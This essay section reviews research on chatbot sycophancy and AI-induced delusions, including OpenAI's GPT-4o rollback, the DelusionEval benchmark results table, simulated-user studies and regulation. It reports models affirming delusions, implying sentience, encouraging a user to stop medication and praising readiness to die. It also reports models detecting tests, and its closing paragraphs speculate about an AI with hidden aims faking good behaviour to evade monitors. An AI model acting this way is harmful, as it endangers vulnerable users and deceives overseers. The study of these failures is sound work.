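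OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't stop the update. The new version did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". On the night of Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before every conversation. *AI-Induced Psychosis* reproduces both versions. The old one included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

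The restored version could still do a great deal of harm. Allan Brooks's three-week spiral began on 6 May, a week after the rollback. Torres's delusion also came in May, and the spiral personas had begun to multiply at the start of April, before the faulty update. The update illustrates how user approval produces flattery, but it was in use for only a few days and can't explain most of the cases.

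OpenAI trained GPT-5, released that August, to be less sycophantic by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that in early trials, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. The trials are better evidence than the designed prompts, because a model can learn to pass a particular kind of test. But they measured a random sample of replies, which reveals little about the rare, very long conversations in which people become deluded.

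OpenAI's next tests suggest that those conversations had remained a problem. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts and compared the new version with the one from August, which it had just presented as much less sycophantic. On test conversations involving psychosis or mania, the August version behaved as OpenAI wanted only 27 per cent of the time and the new one 92 per cent, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, the score rose from 50 to 97 per cent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* puts the overall reduction in unwanted responses at 65 to 80 per cent. These are automated scores on deliberately hard cases, based on OpenAI's own definition of a good reply, and they don't measure how many users became ill.

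Many users, however, complained that GPT-5 was formal and distant, and OpenAI made it warmer, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier*. OpenAI had also brought GPT-4o back for paying users. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that feedback from users who liked the model had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is.

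OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. If that is a share of OpenAI's 800 million weekly users, it is about 800,000 people. Business and school customers could keep using the model in custom chatbots until 3 April. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it would remain available to developers, so another company could still build a companion app with it. The withdrawal seems to have had an effect, since posts about spiral personas fell sharply afterwards.

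### Replaying conversations that went wrong

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on chat logs from people who had experienced delusional spirals, using 18 of the 19 users in the earlier study. GPT-4o had written nine-tenths of the chatbot messages in the full collection. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and chose 677 conversation histories. Some were used to test more than one behaviour, so only 589 were unique.

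Each history clearly shows one of 16 behaviours. Five are forms of sycophancy, such as attributing grand significance to the user. Four concern delusions, including endorsing one or implying that the chatbot is sentient. Three concern the chatbot's relationship with the user, such as expressing romantic interest. Two involve encouraging or facilitating violence or self-harm, and two involve discouraging them.

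Suppose a history contains ten messages from the user. The model being tested reads the first and replies, and a second model, GPT-5.1, rates the reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question. The researchers discard the reply. When the model answers the user's second message, it sees the original conversation up to that point, including what the original chatbot wrote. The history yields ten replies, and a model's score is the percentage of all its replies that show the behaviour.

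Moore and colleagues tested 16 models. The table gives the results for ten of them on five behaviours, as percentages of replies. A high score is bad in every column except the last.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Implies it is sentient | Expresses romantic interest | Facilitates violence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 14.6 | 28.0 |
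| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 6.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 13.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
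| Qwen3.5-397B (high reasoning) | 19.8 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 17.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 14.9 | 37.4 |

The first row makes every model look better than it should. The researchers picked these histories because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, and a model's replies vary between attempts, so even the same model would probably do better on a second try. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and it endorsed delusions less than half as often when the researchers reran it. The rerun is the fairer comparison. Across the four delusion behaviours, GPT-4o scored 50.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 15.6 per cent, a fall of about two-thirds.

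That is real progress, but newer or larger models weren't always safer. GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest nearly three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. The small Qwen model rarely endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so a low score in the first column doesn't make a model safe.

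GPT-5.4 has almost stopped endorsing delusions, but in about one reply in seven it still implied that it was sentient. When a user reminded it of a promise to make it feel things, it answered that the user had made it "feel what it means to be the one who is reset". For an AI that needs help, implying sentience may matter more than endorsing delusions, since people may work for a chatbot they believe is conscious. Some of these replies are probably role-play, which a rating model can't easily distinguish from sincere claims. The chatbots may not distinguish them well either. In one case, a Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive. It then told her that this was the mission it was born for.

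GPT-5.4 did worse in longer conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the history, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Every extra hundred messages raised its rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, even after controlling for how often the original chatbot had already behaved that way. Even at a rate of 1.2 per cent, a user who gets 500 replies in conversations like these can expect six that endorse a delusion.

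### Simulated users

Real logs are scarce and private, so most other researchers simulate users. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, published as a preprint in April 2026. They created Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They compared how five models responded to him at the start of a conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116.

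GPT-4o began by denying that it had emotions or consciousness and ended by calling itself "an emergent mind". When Lee considered stopping his medication, GPT-4o suggested that he record what he noticed while off it. Gemini 3 Pro warned him that his family would try to medicate him or lock him up, and Grok 4.1 Fast wrote admiringly about his readiness to die. GPT-5.2 refused to help him explain the simulation to his family as fact and offered to help write a letter saying that he wasn't okay. Claude Opus 4.5 told him to stop and call someone.

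GPT-5.2 and Claude became more careful as the conversation with Lee went on, whereas GPT-5.4 became less careful with more context in DelusionEval. The model versions differ, but the difference in users may matter more. Lee was a single invented patient whose symptoms became hard to miss. DelusionEval's 18 real users were much more varied, and a model could easily take many of their messages for fiction, poetry or spirituality. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the better models now recognise an obvious delusion than that long conversations no longer make them less careful.

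In *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, Wong describes a broader but less detailed study by researchers at MIT. They started from 18 publicly reported cases in which a chatbot had worsened psychosis, depression, anorexia or one of three other conditions. They had language models play similar users in more than 2,000 scenarios, and a colleague with a background in psychology checked a random sample for plausibility. Another model sorted the conversations by type of harm. The results show where chatbots tend to go wrong, but the researchers had no company data to show how often this happens with real users.

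Simulated users need realistic psychology to be useful. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on simple role-play by giving each simulated patient a network of causes drawn from 516 psychotherapy cases. In one such network, missing work and hearing voices make each other worse. Some links stay hidden until the conversation brings them out. After each practice conversation, a second model tries to reconstruct the network from what the patient said, and training rewards the simulator when the reconstruction matches. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the patients and rated them more authentic than patients from rival simulators. Li and colleagues report that long conversations with these patients exposed safety failures in current AI systems.

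The scoring can also go wrong. In *CoMPASS*, the main AI judge's scores showed six of eight models encouraging a user's attachment significantly more when the user escalated in every way at once, and a model's maker mattered more than its size. A second judge's scores for the same conversations led to the opposite conclusion on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, although the two judges largely agreed about which models were worst. Rankings of chatbots are therefore more trustworthy than claims about exactly how much one has improved.

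### Results for later models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer generations of models, with mixed results. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more of its replies were discouraging or preachy. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to talk of suicide and self-harm, and that it largely fixed this by giving the models new instructions on its own website. In September 2026 it reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1 on a set of tests that includes user wellbeing, and again found that the website's instructions helped. Other companies that build products on these models write their own instructions, which may not include that protection.

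A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that the underlying weakness persists. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra 2026), simulated users with psychosis talked to several models, mostly Claude Haiku 5.5. The models correctly criticised delusional claims presented on their own but affirmed the same claims in conversation. When told to be honest, a model disagreed for a few turns, then drifted back to affirming the claims. Luthra suspects, but hasn't tested, that the model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction. This explanation matches the chat logs, where a chatbot's earlier messages had the largest total effect on its later ones.

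Companies can train against that tendency to some extent. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a test in which a model continues a conversation that an older Claude sometimes handled badly, and reads the older model's replies as its own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 4.1.

### What happens outside the test

A test that replays old messages leaves out the user's reaction. If GPT-5.4 had told Brooks on the first evening that his idea was vague, he might have stopped, and the remaining 3,000 pages would not exist. The test may therefore exaggerate the danger by putting the model in a situation that its own replies might have prevented. But it may also understate the danger, because a real user who gets an unwelcome answer can rephrase the question, start a new chat or switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

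DelusionEval also leaves out memory. It gives a model one conversation, while ChatGPT can carry information from one chat to the next. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly. Starting a new chat helps less if the chatbot's memory already describes the user as a chosen messenger. Moore and colleagues suggest that memory and other features of the live product may partly explain why GPT-4o did so much worse in the original logs than in their rerun.

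A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. To protect users' privacy, Moore and colleagues replaced names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in an intimate chat and might reveal the test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal workings largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this has changed its behaviour only modestly, but it makes a good score harder to interpret.

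### Product changes and laws

Companies have added protections around the model as well. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes moving sensitive conversations to safer models, expanding access to crisis hotlines and reminding people to take breaks in long sessions. For minors, OpenAI has introduced parental controls and a system that estimates a user's age, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports.

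Governments want similar safeguards. In December 2025, 42 US states demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires them to remind known minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Also in December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules that would require human-like chatbots to suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use.

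Reminders are easy to add, but the reported cases give little reason to think they help much. Brooks would have seen up to 150 of the Chinese reminders in his 300 hours. Google says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI, and Micky Small went on for four weeks after ChatGPT admitted it had misled her. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites work by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues which found that warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them. Moving a troubled user to a model that disagrees with him is more promising, since a second chatbot's opinion freed Brooks from his delusion.

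### Accidents and deliberate persuasion

Nearly all of these measures address cases where a chatbot unintentionally causes harm by agreeing with someone until they become delusional. The bar for this has probably risen at OpenAI and Anthropic, and less clearly at Google and xAI, whose models did badly in both comparisons.

An operator who wants to persuade somebody faces far weaker obstacles. Some safeguards restrict what a company's customers can do with its model. GPT-5.2, for instance, mostly argued against conspiracy theories when researchers instructed it to promote them. But an operator can choose a more compliant model, or download one whose weights are public and train the safeguards away. A company that operates its own model controls both the training and the system prompt.

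Less sycophancy might even help a deliberate persuader. A sensible user learns to discount praise from a chatbot that always agrees with him, but he comes to trust one that often corrects him and is usually right. That trust would let the chatbot mislead him on the one occasion when it mattered.

A capable AI with its own aims would be harder still to catch this way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to keep patching visible symptoms until AIs are smart enough to fake the behaviour engineers are looking for. More generally, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its alignment tests that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. An AI with its own aims could treat every vulnerable user impeccably, because telling thousands of strangers that they are prophets would gain it nothing and attract attention. A detector for signs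 of psychosis would also find nothing to flag while the AI discussed with a calm, well-rested engineer whether an odd log entry was worth reporting.
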